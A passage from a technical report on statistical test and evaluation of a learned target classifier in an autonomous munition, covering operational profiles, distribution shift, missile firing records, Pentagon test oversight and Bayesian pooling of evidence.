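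A successful fix would reduce this risk, but the buyer can't assume the fix worked, since that is what the test must show. The buyer could divide the total risk among the attempts, allowing 5% on the first, 2.5% on the second, 1.25% on the third, and so on, which never adds up to more than 10%. The first three zero-failure tests would then require 2,995, 3,688 and 4,380 encounters.

The encounters also have to be new each time, because a classifier retrained on the truck it misidentified may identify that truck correctly without having improved on any other vehicle.

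### Choosing the best of several models

Testing several models at once has the same effect as repeated attempts. Suppose a supplier runs ten classifiers through the same 2,302 encounters and submits one that made no mistakes. If all ten have failure rates exactly at the limit and their errors are unrelated, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that chance, but the supplier would have to show by how much.

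Choosing the model with the best test score also makes that model look better than it is. If ten models each fail on 1% of encounters and testers try each on 1,000, there is about an even chance that the best-scoring model will have five failures or fewer, which would put its measured failure rate at no more than half the true one. The benchmarking system that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026 could have this problem if it ranks many new models on the same test cases.

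The simplest solution is to choose a model on one set of encounters and demonstrate its failure rate on another. If only one set is available, the buyer can allow each of the ten models a 1% risk, which keeps the total risk within 10% even if the models' errors are related. Each model would then have to complete 4,603 encounters without a failure. All ten can use the same encounters, so testing them takes twice as many encounters as testing one model at a 10% risk. The buyer has to know how many models the supplier tried, including those it never submitted.

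## Whether test inputs resemble wartime inputs

All these acceptance plans assume that test encounters come from the same distribution as the encounters the munition will face in use. The same classifier can stay within the limit in a farming district and exceed it at a container port, so a pass on a test range supports a claim about wartime performance only if the mix of encounters on the range is similar to the mix in the war.

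### The operational profile

The usual way to describe the conditions of use is an operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. In a set of slides, Musa (1999) gives the start of one for a telephone service, in which 18% of operations are answered voice calls to users without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones and 15% are fax calls. Testers list the conditions, weight each by its expected frequency, and add up the weighted failure rates:

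Overall failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of encounters) × (failure rate in that condition)

Suppose the munition's classifier often mistakes a truck with a high, tarpaulin-covered load for a launcher. Such trucks are rare in peacetime but common when families flee with their belongings.

| Civilian vehicle | Failure rate | Share of test encounters | Share of wartime encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
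| Truck piled high under a tarpaulin | 5% | 1% | 20% |
| All others | 0.01% | 99% | 80% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.06%** | **1.0%** |

The classifier's failure rate is within the 1-in-1,000 limit on the test range but ten times the limit in the war. The classifier has a 25% chance of completing 2,302 test encounters without a failure, because only about 23 of them would involve a truck under a tarpaulin.

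The mix of test inputs can also mislead testers who measure only accuracy. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure 94% accuracy with nine cats for every dog, but 86% with nine dogs for every cat. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%.

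The many conditions in a realistic profile are not independent. Snow and low sun, for example, both come with winter. In Wiesbrock's method, testers specify how often each condition occurs and some simple rules for how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm computes the frequency of every combination. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes another method for software, in which testers list the states of use and the probability of moving from each state to the next. Wiesbrock's main example is driverless trains. A railway can count how often its trains meet fog or a level crossing, but testers cannot count how often a component will meet trucks in a war that has not started.

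### Two general bounds

Two mathematical bounds limit how much higher the wartime failure rate can be than the test rate. The total variation distance between two distributions, written d here, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of encounters. The encounters on which the classifier fails are one such set, so:

Wartime failure rate ≤ test failure rate + d

In the example, the share of trucks under tarpaulins rises from 1% to 20%, so d is 0.19 and the bound is about 19%. The true wartime failure rate is 1%, but the bound is much higher because it allows for a classifier that fails on every additional truck under a tarpaulin.

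A bound that adds d is almost useless for showing that failures are rare. Even if the classifier never failed in the test distribution, the bound could not show a wartime failure rate below 1 in 1,000 unless d were below 1 in 1,000. A single new type of vehicle that made up 1% of wartime encounters would make d too large.

The other bound uses the density ratio, which is how many times more common an encounter is in war than in the test. If this ratio is at most r for every encounter, then no failure can become more than r times as frequent:

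Wartime failure rate ≤ r × test failure rate

Here r is 20, so the bound is 1.2%, which is close to the true figure. But to show a wartime rate of at most 1 in 1,000 this way, testers would need to show a test rate of at most 1 in 20,000, which takes 46,051 encounters without a failure at 90% confidence. If the war includes any kind of encounter that could not occur in the test, r is infinite and the bound gives no information.

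Testers cannot measure d or r before a war because both depend on the wartime distribution. Recordings from an earlier war show only that war's inputs, which may differ from the next war's. Comparing two sets of images directly does not work either. The sets will probably have no image in common, so the estimated distance would be 1, the maximum, even if both sets came from the same road.

Suppose testers somehow obtained encounters from the coming war. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters are of an unforeseen kind, they would need 2,302 encounters with no unforeseen kinds among them. If they had that many labelled encounters, they could test the classifier on them directly and would not need to bound the share of unforeseen kinds.

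### Testing when the profile is uncertain

Testers who know the kinds of encounter to expect, but not how common each will be, can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives such a limit for when the mix of encounters in use differs from the mix in the test.

Let nᵢ be the number of failure-free trials in class i, wᵢ that class's share of encounters in use, and qᵢ its unknown failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in any class is the product of all the terms (1 − qᵢ)ⁿⁱ. At confidence C, testers can rule out any set of failure rates that makes this chance smaller than 1 − C. Of the sets that remain, the worst for the user puts nearly all the failures in the class with the fewest trials relative to its use. This gives a slightly cautious formula:

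Upper limit on the failure rate = −ln(1 − C) × (the largest value of wᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

If the shares in the test match those in use, this becomes the usual 2.3/n at 90% confidence, or 3/n at 95%, where n is the number of trials.

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 failure-free trials in five classes, which support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Only six of the trials are in the rarest class. If that class's share of use rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the upper limit rises to about 4%. The formula gives 5% because it is least accurate for classes with few trials. Adding 300 trials in the rarest class reduces the worst case to about 0.2%. Adding 300 in every class, 1,500 in all, restores the original limit for any change of up to ten percentage points in a class's share.

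If trucks under tarpaulins make up a fifth of the munition's wartime encounters, 23 failure-free encounters with them leave an upper limit of about 2% on its wartime failure rate. Testers would need 461 such encounters to restore the 1-in-1,000 limit, so they would have to stage 438 more. The 46,051 encounters that the density-ratio bound required would also include about 461 with these trucks, but testers would have to stage about 45,600 others as well.

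If nobody knows which class will become common, the buyer can set one maximum share that applies to each class. If there are 20 classes and none will exceed 20% of encounters, testers need 461 failure-free encounters in each class, or 9,220 in total. That would take about 46 days on a range that stages 200 encounters a day.

This calculation assumes that every wartime encounter belongs to one of the classes and that the failure rate within each class is the same in war as in the test. Engineers at a nuclear plant are in a better position, because the safety analysis lists the events to which the protection system must respond. Sizewell B's system went through 5,000 simulated demands of this kind. A range crew that tests the munition with clean green tarpaulins learns little about dusty blue ones if the classifier treats the two differently. The buyer can split the class by colour, but must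 eventually stop splitting and assume that the remaining differences don't matter.

### A reliability model for learned components

Researchers in Britain have tried to make those classes extremely small. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine an operational profile with many tests around each known input. Their model has four steps:

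1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell will occur in use, by smoothing the distribution of a collected dataset.
3. Pick random inputs within each cell and measure how often the classifier gets them wrong. This is a test of local robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input change the answer.
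4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its frequency and add up the results.

The first test of this method used a classifier that sorts points on a square into two classes, with the square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate of the cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raised the average to 0.49%, because the errors clustered near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were also most common.

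The same classifier got 1.8% of its ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the model's estimate and its 97.5% upper limit, which were both 0.49%. If the test points came from the profile, their error rate is a direct estimate of the failure probability, and the model's limit looks far too low. One likely reason is that Dong and colleagues have no labels for cells that contain no data, so they take the classifier's majority answer in each one as correct. An empty cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong then counts as having no failures.

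Photographs have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers (8 or 16 in their benchmark tests), estimate the profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognizes six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real ground vehicle that recognizes five kinds of traffic sign. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated failure rate of the underwater vehicle's network. On the ground vehicle, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and may have made the network less reliable overall.

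Such experiments are useful for comparing two versions of a network, but they do not solve the munition's problem, because the model assumes that the collected dataset represents future use. Dong and colleagues concede that this is often untrue, partly because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples for each class. They suggest that experts adjust the dataset, or that engineers update the profile with data collected in operation. If the munition's profile came from peacetime recordings, the model would multiply carefully measured failure rates by input frequencies that are wrong for wartime.

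### How quickly performance falls on unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the inputs that developers used to train and test a model. Many critics call neural networks brittle, meaning that they work well on familiar inputs and break down on others. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) disputes both claims.

Lohn compares performance on familiar inputs with safety integrity levels, the grades of reliability that industrial standards assign according to risk. The general standard IEC 61508 runs from roughly one failure in 10 uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4 for systems that operate only occasionally. The best image classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in 100 images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they would reach only level 1. The munition's limit of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to level 3. Standards for continuous operation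 are much stricter. A classifier that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to stay below one error in 1,000 hours.

Lohn measured performance on unfamiliar inputs by altering 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and covered patches, at ten levels of severity. The five networks he tested usually lost accuracy gradually, though some alterations caused sharper drops. Many small covered patches, which resemble snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch of the same total area. Lohn also cites the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2, which got 5% of words wrong in clear recordings of people reading aloud and 23% wrong in speech with Indian accents. Human listeners got 6% and 22% wrong.

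These results are good evidence against sudden collapse, but a gradual decline can still push the failure rate far past a strict limit. A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99% would hardly show on Lohn's graphs, but it multiplies the number of failures by ten. The later radar experiments by Liu and colleagues, described above, are less encouraging.

Lohn suggests a new kind of integrity level that sets acceptable failure rates for different degrees of unfamiliarity, from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD". Certifiers would also estimate how often each degree will occur. This amounts to an operational profile whose conditions are degrees of unfamiliarity, so it still requires knowing how often each condition will arise in wartime. But it makes the buyer decide what should happen in conditions the developers did not expect.

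Software that detects unfamiliar inputs can help if the system has a safe alternative to acting on them. Lohn points out that a car with no steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. The munition can refrain from attacking, so a detector that returned "no decision" for strange vehicles would reduce misidentifications, but the munition would also attack fewer launchers. Testers would still have to measure how often the detector treats a strange truck as familiar. Vehicles that an enemy deliberately makes look familiar are a separate problem.

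### What the Pentagon requires of test data

The Department of Defense's manual of December 2024 on testing AI-enabled systems asks for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The independent test data that testers keep from the developers must:

- use existing scenarios, such as those the department prepares for defence planning
- be representative of operations, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs
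- take account of the training and validation data while also containing new, out-of-distribution examples

The data may be real, synthetic or both. Under the manual, the dataset should also grow over time to cover more of the conditions of use, and the requirements and test plans should define that growth.

Planning scenarios are sensible to use because they are at least an explicit guess about a future war, but a dataset can match a scenario that turns out to be wrong. If testers add 500 unusual vehicles to 2,302 representative encounters and count all the failures together, they get a failure rate for a mix that nobody expects to meet. They should score the two groups separately or weight each class by its expected share. Lohn had proposed setting an acceptable failure rate for unfamiliar inputs, but the manual's rules for datasets do not set one.

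The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, so it covers the munition's classifier. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The department says it will extend the manual when procedures for testing these methods mature. It also plans to revise its testing policies by the end of 2026, which could change the exclusion.

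### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. These incidents show how a change in the operational profile can make misidentification more dangerous, although Patriot identified aircraft by rules that engineers had written rather than with a learned component.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were few missiles and very many friendly flights. A misidentification rate per aircraft that seems tolerable when most objects are hostile can cause many more deaths when nearly all are friendly.

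Besides the problem with the mix of aircraft, the board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly. Many training exercises had already revealed this fault and nobody had fixed it, so better sampling of wartime conditions would not have helped with it.

### Heat in the Mojave Desert

In July 2026, nearly 10,000 troops took part in Project Convergence-Capstone 6, a ten-day US Army exercise in the Mojave Desert. They tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and military formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The opposing force could act freely and jam signals, which made the exercise more realistic than a scripted test.

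The Wall Street Journal reported widespread problems. A summary of its article by the news site Minval describes servers that overheated, batteries that drained and would not recharge, and antennas that worked only intermittently. One drone had to land early because of the heat, and others lost contact after the wind carried them behind ridges. Retraining a neural network would not fix these hardware and communications faults. Neither account describes a learned component misidentifying a target. Minval does mention that AI tools sped up the choice of targets, but this does not mean the choices were more accurate.

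The exercise may have produced few trials of learned components. Minval adds that at times the drones were not fully autonomous and their operators had no help from AI. A low number of reported misidentifications would therefore be weak evidence that the software was reliable.

If heat affected the munition, testers would need to find out how. A processor that shuts down produces no output, which the requirement treats as no decision. A hot sensor might produce a noisy image that causes the classifier to label a truck as a launcher. Testers can save that image and rerun it on a cool processor. If the frozen classifier makes the same mistake, it cannot handle that image, and the operational profile should include hot sensors. If it classifies the image correctly, the processor was probably at fault.

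The Army has treated success in harsh conditions as evidence of success in milder ones. In 2020 it held an earlier Project Convergence exercise at Yuma, in the Arizona desert, where temperatures reached 120°F (49°C). *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (Defense News, 2020) reports that the exercise's commander said that if the Army could succeed there, it could succeed nearly anywhere in the world. This reasoning is plausible for overheating, because a battery that survives 49°C should survive 30°C, but it is weak for a classifier, which may recognize trucks on bare sand and fail to recognize them in a forest or a snow-covered town.

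Hardware faults can also bias the sample of encounters. Soldiers in the Mojave flew their drones only for limited periods and used no more than half of the maximum flight time, to save the batteries and avoid losing aircraft. If batteries fail on the hottest afternoons, the test will include no encounters from those hours, no matter how many it includes from cooler ones. If 5% of wartime encounters happen in such heat, the component could fail in all of them, so the test could not rule out an overall failure rate of 5%.

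## Live firings of missiles and munitions: what a few shots show

A live firing exposes the whole weapon to the heat, dust and vibration that testing the classifier alone leaves out, but it destroys the weapon, so testers can seldom afford more than a few dozen firings. A short run of successes can demonstrate only modest reliability under the exact bounds given earlier.

| Result | Reliability supported at 90% confidence |
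|---|---|
| 5 successes in 5 firings | 63% |
| 10 in 10 | 79% |
| 20 in 20 | 89% |
| 19 in 20 | 82% |

A weapon that works only 63% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Even 20 successes in 20 firings are far too few to show that the munition meets its limit of 1 failure in 1,000.

### Three firing records

The United States defends its territory against long-range missiles with Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD). Its interceptors, based in Alaska and California, release a "kill vehicle" to collide with a warhead in space. From October 1999 to December 2023, GMD hit its target in 12 of 20 intercept tests, not counting one in which the target failed.

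The US and British navies both use the Trident II, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, and test it without warheads. After four launches in September 2025, the U.S. Navy (2025) counted 197 successful flights in total. Britain has launched six of the missiles since 2000. The first four launches succeeded, but in June 2016 a missile from HMS Vengeance veered off course, and in January 2024 one from HMS Vanguard fell into the sea close to the submarine.

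Each limit in the table, taken separately, has at most a 10% chance of being wrong if the firings were independent trials under the same conditions.

| Record | Successes | Lower limit on reliability | Upper limit on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMD, 1999–2023 | 12 of 20 | 43% | 75% |
| GMD prototypes, 1999–2005 | 5 of 10 | 27% | 73% |
| GMD production interceptors, 2006–2023 | 7 of 10 | 45% | 88% |
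| British Trident, 2000–2024 | 4 of 6 | 33% | 91% |

The table omits the US Trident record because the Navy's figure counts successes but not attempts. With no failures, 197 successes would support a reliability of 98.8%. Five failures would lower that to 95.5%, and ten to about 93%.

Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, so the two records should be similar. The chance of two or more failures in six launches is 3% if the missile fails 5% of the time, and about 0.2% if it fails 1.2% of the time. Six launches are too few to tell whether Britain was unlucky or its launches differ in some way that matters, such as the submarine or the test equipment.

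### Deciding which shots to count

These records depend on decisions about what to include. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* has a separate column for a "no test", in which the target failed. GMD had one in May 2007, when the target fell short and the interceptor stayed in its silo. Leaving that test out is reasonable, since the interceptor had no target to hit. Counting it as a failure would lower GMD's 90% limit from 43% to 41%.

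It is sometimes harder to decide whether a failure should count. In February 2005 a GMD interceptor did not launch because the silo's equipment was faulty. The interceptor's supplier might call that a no-test, but in an attack the same fault would have left a city undefended. After the 2024 Trident failure, the British Ministry of Defence said that the anomaly was specific to the event and had no implications for the wider system. Dropping that launch would raise the lower limit on Britain's success rate from 33% to 42%. Testers should therefore decide before firing which faults will void a shot, and should include only faults in equipment that the weapon would not need in war.

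The number of trials can be unclear even when everything works. Wasserbly reports in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* that in March 2019 two GMD interceptors flew against a single target. The Missile Defense Agency (MDA), which runs the programme, called this one successful test. A supplier could claim two successes, but the trials were not independent because the interceptors shared a target, a day and a set of sensors.

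The design also changed between shots. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016), the ten GMD tests up to February 2005 used prototype and surrogate parts, and every interceptor took off from the same Pacific atoll. Defense Daily's *MDA Tests New Three-Stage Booster For Missile Defense System* describes a new booster that first flew in 2021. Counting only the latest design would leave very few shots. The last four GMD intercept tests all succeeded, which on its own would support a reliability of 56%. Even that figure is too high, because an analyst who starts counting just after the last failure has chosen the starting point by looking at the results.

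Scripted conditions make a record look better than wartime performance would be. Crews usually know roughly when a test target will appear and where it will come from. Difficult conditions also tend to come late in a programme. Defense Daily's *MDA Successfully Conducts First Test of GBI Against ICBM-Style Target* reports GMD's first test against a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. That test took place in 2017, nearly 18 years after GMD's first intercept attempt. The Union of Concerned Scientists recommends looking at the range of conditions as well as the number of hits.

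Pooling different weapons is worse still. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) gives 86 hits in 105 attempts since 2001 for four systems combined, including the shorter-range Patriot and Aegis. By December 2021 the agency's count was 92 of 112, which would support a reliability between 77% and 87%. The upper limit for GMD alone is 75%, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how well the United States could stop a long-range missile.

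### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a torpedo the Navy had hardly tested in realistic conditions. Its secret magnetic exploder was supposed to sense a ship's steel hull and detonate underneath it. In 1926 the Navy fired two live torpedoes with an early version of the exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it. One success in two shots supports a reliability of at least 5% at 90% confidence. The Navy still fired no more live warheads in tests before the war, partly because a torpedo cost about $10,000. Crews fired many practice torpedoes, but these had water-filled heads so that the crews could recover them.

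The torpedo had at least three serious faults:

- It ran about 10 feet too deep. The practice heads were lighter than live ones, and the depth sensor gave a false reading at speed.
- The magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all. The Earth's magnetic field in the Pacific differs from the field off New England, where the Navy had developed it.
- The contact exploder, which was supposed to work when the torpedo struck a hull, often jammed on a square hit.

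Each fault helped to hide the next. A torpedo that ran too deep could not strike the hull, and while the magnetic exploder was causing failures, nobody had much reason to suspect the contact exploder. Submarine captains complained from the first weeks of the war, and the Navy's ordnance bureau tended to blame their aim. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia and measured the depth of the holes. A year later Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one Japanese ship, and most of them hit without exploding. Lockwood's staff then dropped ten inert warheads from a crane onto a steel plate, and seven of the exploders failed. A lighter firing pin solved the problem in the autumn of 1943, almost two years after the United States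 entered the war.

If 70% of square hits were duds, five realistic shots before the war would have had a 99.8% chance of producing at least one dud, while thousands more practice shots with water-filled heads would have produced none.

### What a firing tests in a learned seeker

Suppose the munition flies for a minute and its seeker (the sensor and the classifier behind it) records 30 frames a second. One firing then produces 1,800 frames, but for the reasons given earlier they count as a single engagement. If the target is a surrogate launcher standing alone, the firing provides one trial of detection and no trials of misidentification, because there is no civilian vehicle for the seeker to misidentify.

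Testers can get more data from each shot by parking civilian vehicles along the route. Twenty firings, each passing ten vehicles, would give 200 encounters. If encounters on the same flight have a correlation of 0.05, the 200 are equivalent to about 138 independent trials. With no failures, that would support an upper limit of about 1 in 60 on the misidentification rate, which is tighter than 20 trials could support but still far from 1 in 1,000.

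The firing is useful for testing the classifier mainly because the weapon acts on the classifier's output. When the classifier picks out a vehicle, the munition turns towards it, and the turn changes the next image. The classifier might correct a brief mistake as the vehicle grows larger in view, or the mistake might steer the munition to where the real target is no longer in view. Replaying recorded images would not reveal either outcome, because the recording does not change when the classifier errs.

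### Captive-carry flights and hardware-in-the-loop runs

Two cheaper tests add trials without destroying weapons. In a captive-carry flight, an aircraft carries the weapon or its seeker over the range without releasing it, and the seeker searches as it would after launch. In a hardware-in-the-loop run, engineers mount the real seeker and guidance computer in a laboratory and show them an artificial scene. A simulation calculates how the weapon would respond to its steering commands and updates the scene to match. The Department of Defense's manual *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) says evaluators should use data from operational test events, and it includes hardware-in-the-loop tests among those events.

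| | Live firing | Captive carry | Hardware in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Real | Real | Artificial |
| Steering changes what the seeker sees | Yes | No | Yes, by simulation |
| Launch shock and heat of flight | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Final approach to the target | Yes | No | By simulation |
| Fuze and warhead | If fitted | No | No |

Captive carry is the best source of misidentification trials for the munition, since the vehicles, light and weather are real. If each flight passes 40 civilian vehicles, 58 flights would supply the required 2,302 encounters. If the encounters within each flight have a correlation of 0.05, testers would need about 170 flights to get evidence equal to 2,302 independent encounters. A crewed aircraft must stay higher than the munition would in its last seconds, so these flights leave out the closest views. They show whether the classifier would have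 chosen the wrong vehicle at a distance, but testers would need other evidence for what happens after the munition dives.

A laboratory can run a one-minute engagement up to 480 times in an eight-hour day. Repeating one scene tests how the hardware's noise and timing affect the result, but every run uses the same vehicles. New scenes add vehicles, but these are artificial, so testers would have to show that the classifier treats them like real ones.

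### Lethality shots and reliability shots

The Pentagon uses "live fire" testing to mean tests of survivability (how well a system withstands attack) and lethality (how much damage a weapon does to its target). This is narrower than firing a live weapon. The department's manual includes the number of weapons needed to achieve the desired effect and, where it applies, collateral damage. In a lethality test, engineers might set off a warhead beside an old launcher without any flight, which would give good evidence about the warhead but none about the classifier.

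A reliability firing tests whether the weapon works from launch to impact, and may use an inert warhead. The buyer should not pool these firings with shots that test the warhead. If ten munitions found their launchers and ten warheads destroyed theirs, those are not 20 successes in the same test. If the weapon must both find and destroy the launcher, each set of ten supports a reliability of only 79% for its own step.

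### The case for a few shots

Firings are good at finding large faults. In five firings, a fault that ruins half of all shots has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, one that ruins a fifth has a 67% chance, and one that ruins 1 in 100 has a 5% chance. Firings can also find faults that ground tests miss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Early Christmas Present* reports a GMD test in December 2010 in which the target flew properly, the interceptor released its kill vehicle and all the sensors worked, but the kill vehicle missed. Investigators traced the miss to vibration in its guidance unit, which ground tests had not revealed.

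Firings also check the simulations that larger estimates depend on, and MDA describes its flight tests as a way to "anchor" its models. Suppose a model predicts that the munition will hit 95% of the time. If the model were right, three misses in five firings would have about a 0.1% chance, so engineers would have to doubt the model. Five hits would be much weaker evidence in its favor, since a weapon with a true hit rate of 80% would hit all five times in about a third of such tests. Engineers learn more by comparing the whole flight with the prediction, including the path, the temperatures and the moment when the classifier first declared a target. This comparison can expose an error in the model after one firing, even if the weapon hits. Bayesian methods address how much a few such checks should add to the buyer's confidence.

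### Who checks the tests in 2025 and 2026

Someone outside the programme has to judge whether the firings were realistic and which failures count. Congress gave that job for major American weapons to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He wrote in the memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

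Sources differ on how large the office was before the order. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian posts, while GAO's breakdown by unit gives the 89 mentioned earlier. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), 82 civilians and 12 military staff actually worked there. By any of these counts, the order removed most of the civilians. The office has since regained some posts.

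The office's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes for four years before it fell to 173. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, gives a fall from 251 to 152, counting only programmes marked for operational testing. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route, and the office's staff told GAO that the services might use this route to avoid required operational and live-fire tests.

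GAO also found that the office's staff had trouble getting test data for about two months after the order ended contractor support, because a contractor managed the records. The staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. As Military Times points out, this is a warning about risk, and GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault the office had missed.

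On 30 July 2026 the office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website and moved them to a network for authorized personnel. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (The Straits Times, 2026). In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports, citing a law that requires an unclassified version without limits on distribution. POGO found that the files were still on the public site on 17 August for anyone who knew the addresses.

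A list of the conditions in which a seeker fails would help an enemy, as the Pentagon fears, but the law already allows a classified version for such details. Without the public reports, outsiders will find it harder to learn how many times a weapon was fired and which shots the testers left out. They need both to calculate a limit like those above.

On 9 January the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that goes further for AI projects. The strategy sets up the monthly Barrier Removal Board, the waiver board mentioned earlier. The "blockers" it covers include test and evaluation, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous in war. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers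 to Efficient AI Development*, he calls such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The commentary in War on the Rocks agrees that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but argues that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now deploys faster.

The board cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that federal law requires for major programmes. It can probably waive the rules that would matter most to the munition's buyer, which require a stated confidence level and test data that developers have never seen, because those rules come from department policy. If it did, a programme could meet its legal duty to test with a handful of successful firings, without showing statistically how often the classifier misidentifies a civilian vehicle.

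## Bayesian combination of development, operational and modelling evidence

A few successful firings show little by themselves, but a supplier usually also has results from thousands of encounters during development. Bayesian inference lets the buyer combine the two. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a belief about the failure probability stated before the test, and revises it with each result. The revised belief, or posterior, gives the chance that this particular classifier meets its limit.

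### Updating a belief with trial results

For trials that are scored right or wrong, the usual prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It gives each possible failure probability p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The binomial probability of k failures in n trials is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, which produces another beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) before the trials becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after them

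Setting a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, sets both to ½ and so favours values close to 0 and 1.

Even the choice between these defaults matters when data are scarce. Suppose the munition's classifier completes 800 operational encounters with civilian vehicles without a failure. The probability that it meets the 1-in-1,000 limit is then 55% with the uniform prior and 79% with the Jeffreys prior.

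### Discounting earlier evidence

Now suppose the same frozen classifier failed once in 5,000 development encounters. Those encounters probably deserve less weight than operational ones because, as Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, test phases differ in realism.

The power prior is a simple way to discount them. The analyst picks a weight w between 0 and 1 and raises the likelihood of the development results to that power:

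Posterior ∝ initial prior × (likelihood of development results)ʷ × likelihood of operational results

With beta distributions, this multiplies the development failures and successes by w before adding them. A weight of 0.2 turns 1 failure in 5,000 encounters into 0.2 failures in 1,000. The table gives the resulting chance that the classifier meets its limit, with the Jeffreys prior as the starting point.

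| Weight on development data | Chance after no failures in 800 operational encounters | Chance after one failure in 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 84% |
| 1 | 99% | 96% |

If the buyer requires a 90% chance that the failure rate is within the limit, a classifier with no operational failures passes only if the weight is above about 0.19. The operational results are not enough to determine the right weight, because even if the operational failure rate were five times the development rate, and so exactly at the limit, the classifier would still have a 45% chance of completing 800 encounters without a failure. The weight is therefore a judgement, and the buyer should fix it before the operational test.

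Discounting also works badly in the common case where operational conditions are harder than development conditions, because it does not correct for the development data underestimating the operational failure rate. Suppose the operational failure rate is known to be twice the development rate. The 5,000 development encounters then count as 2,500 operational ones, but the failure still counts as one, and the chance that the classifier meets its limit is 91%. A weight of 0.5 also reduces the encounters to 2,500, but it halves the failure too and gives 96%. If the operational rate is three times the development rate, the chance falls to 82%, whereas a weight of one third gives 94%.

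Simulated encounters can enter the calculation in the same way, with their own weight. Because they can be run in very large numbers, they can decide the result even at a tiny weight. A million failure-free simulations at a weight of 1 in 400 count as 2,500 encounters, more than the zero-failure test requires. How much weight a simulator deserves, if any, depends on its validity, which the next section discusses.

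### Pooling test phases: the Stryker vehicles

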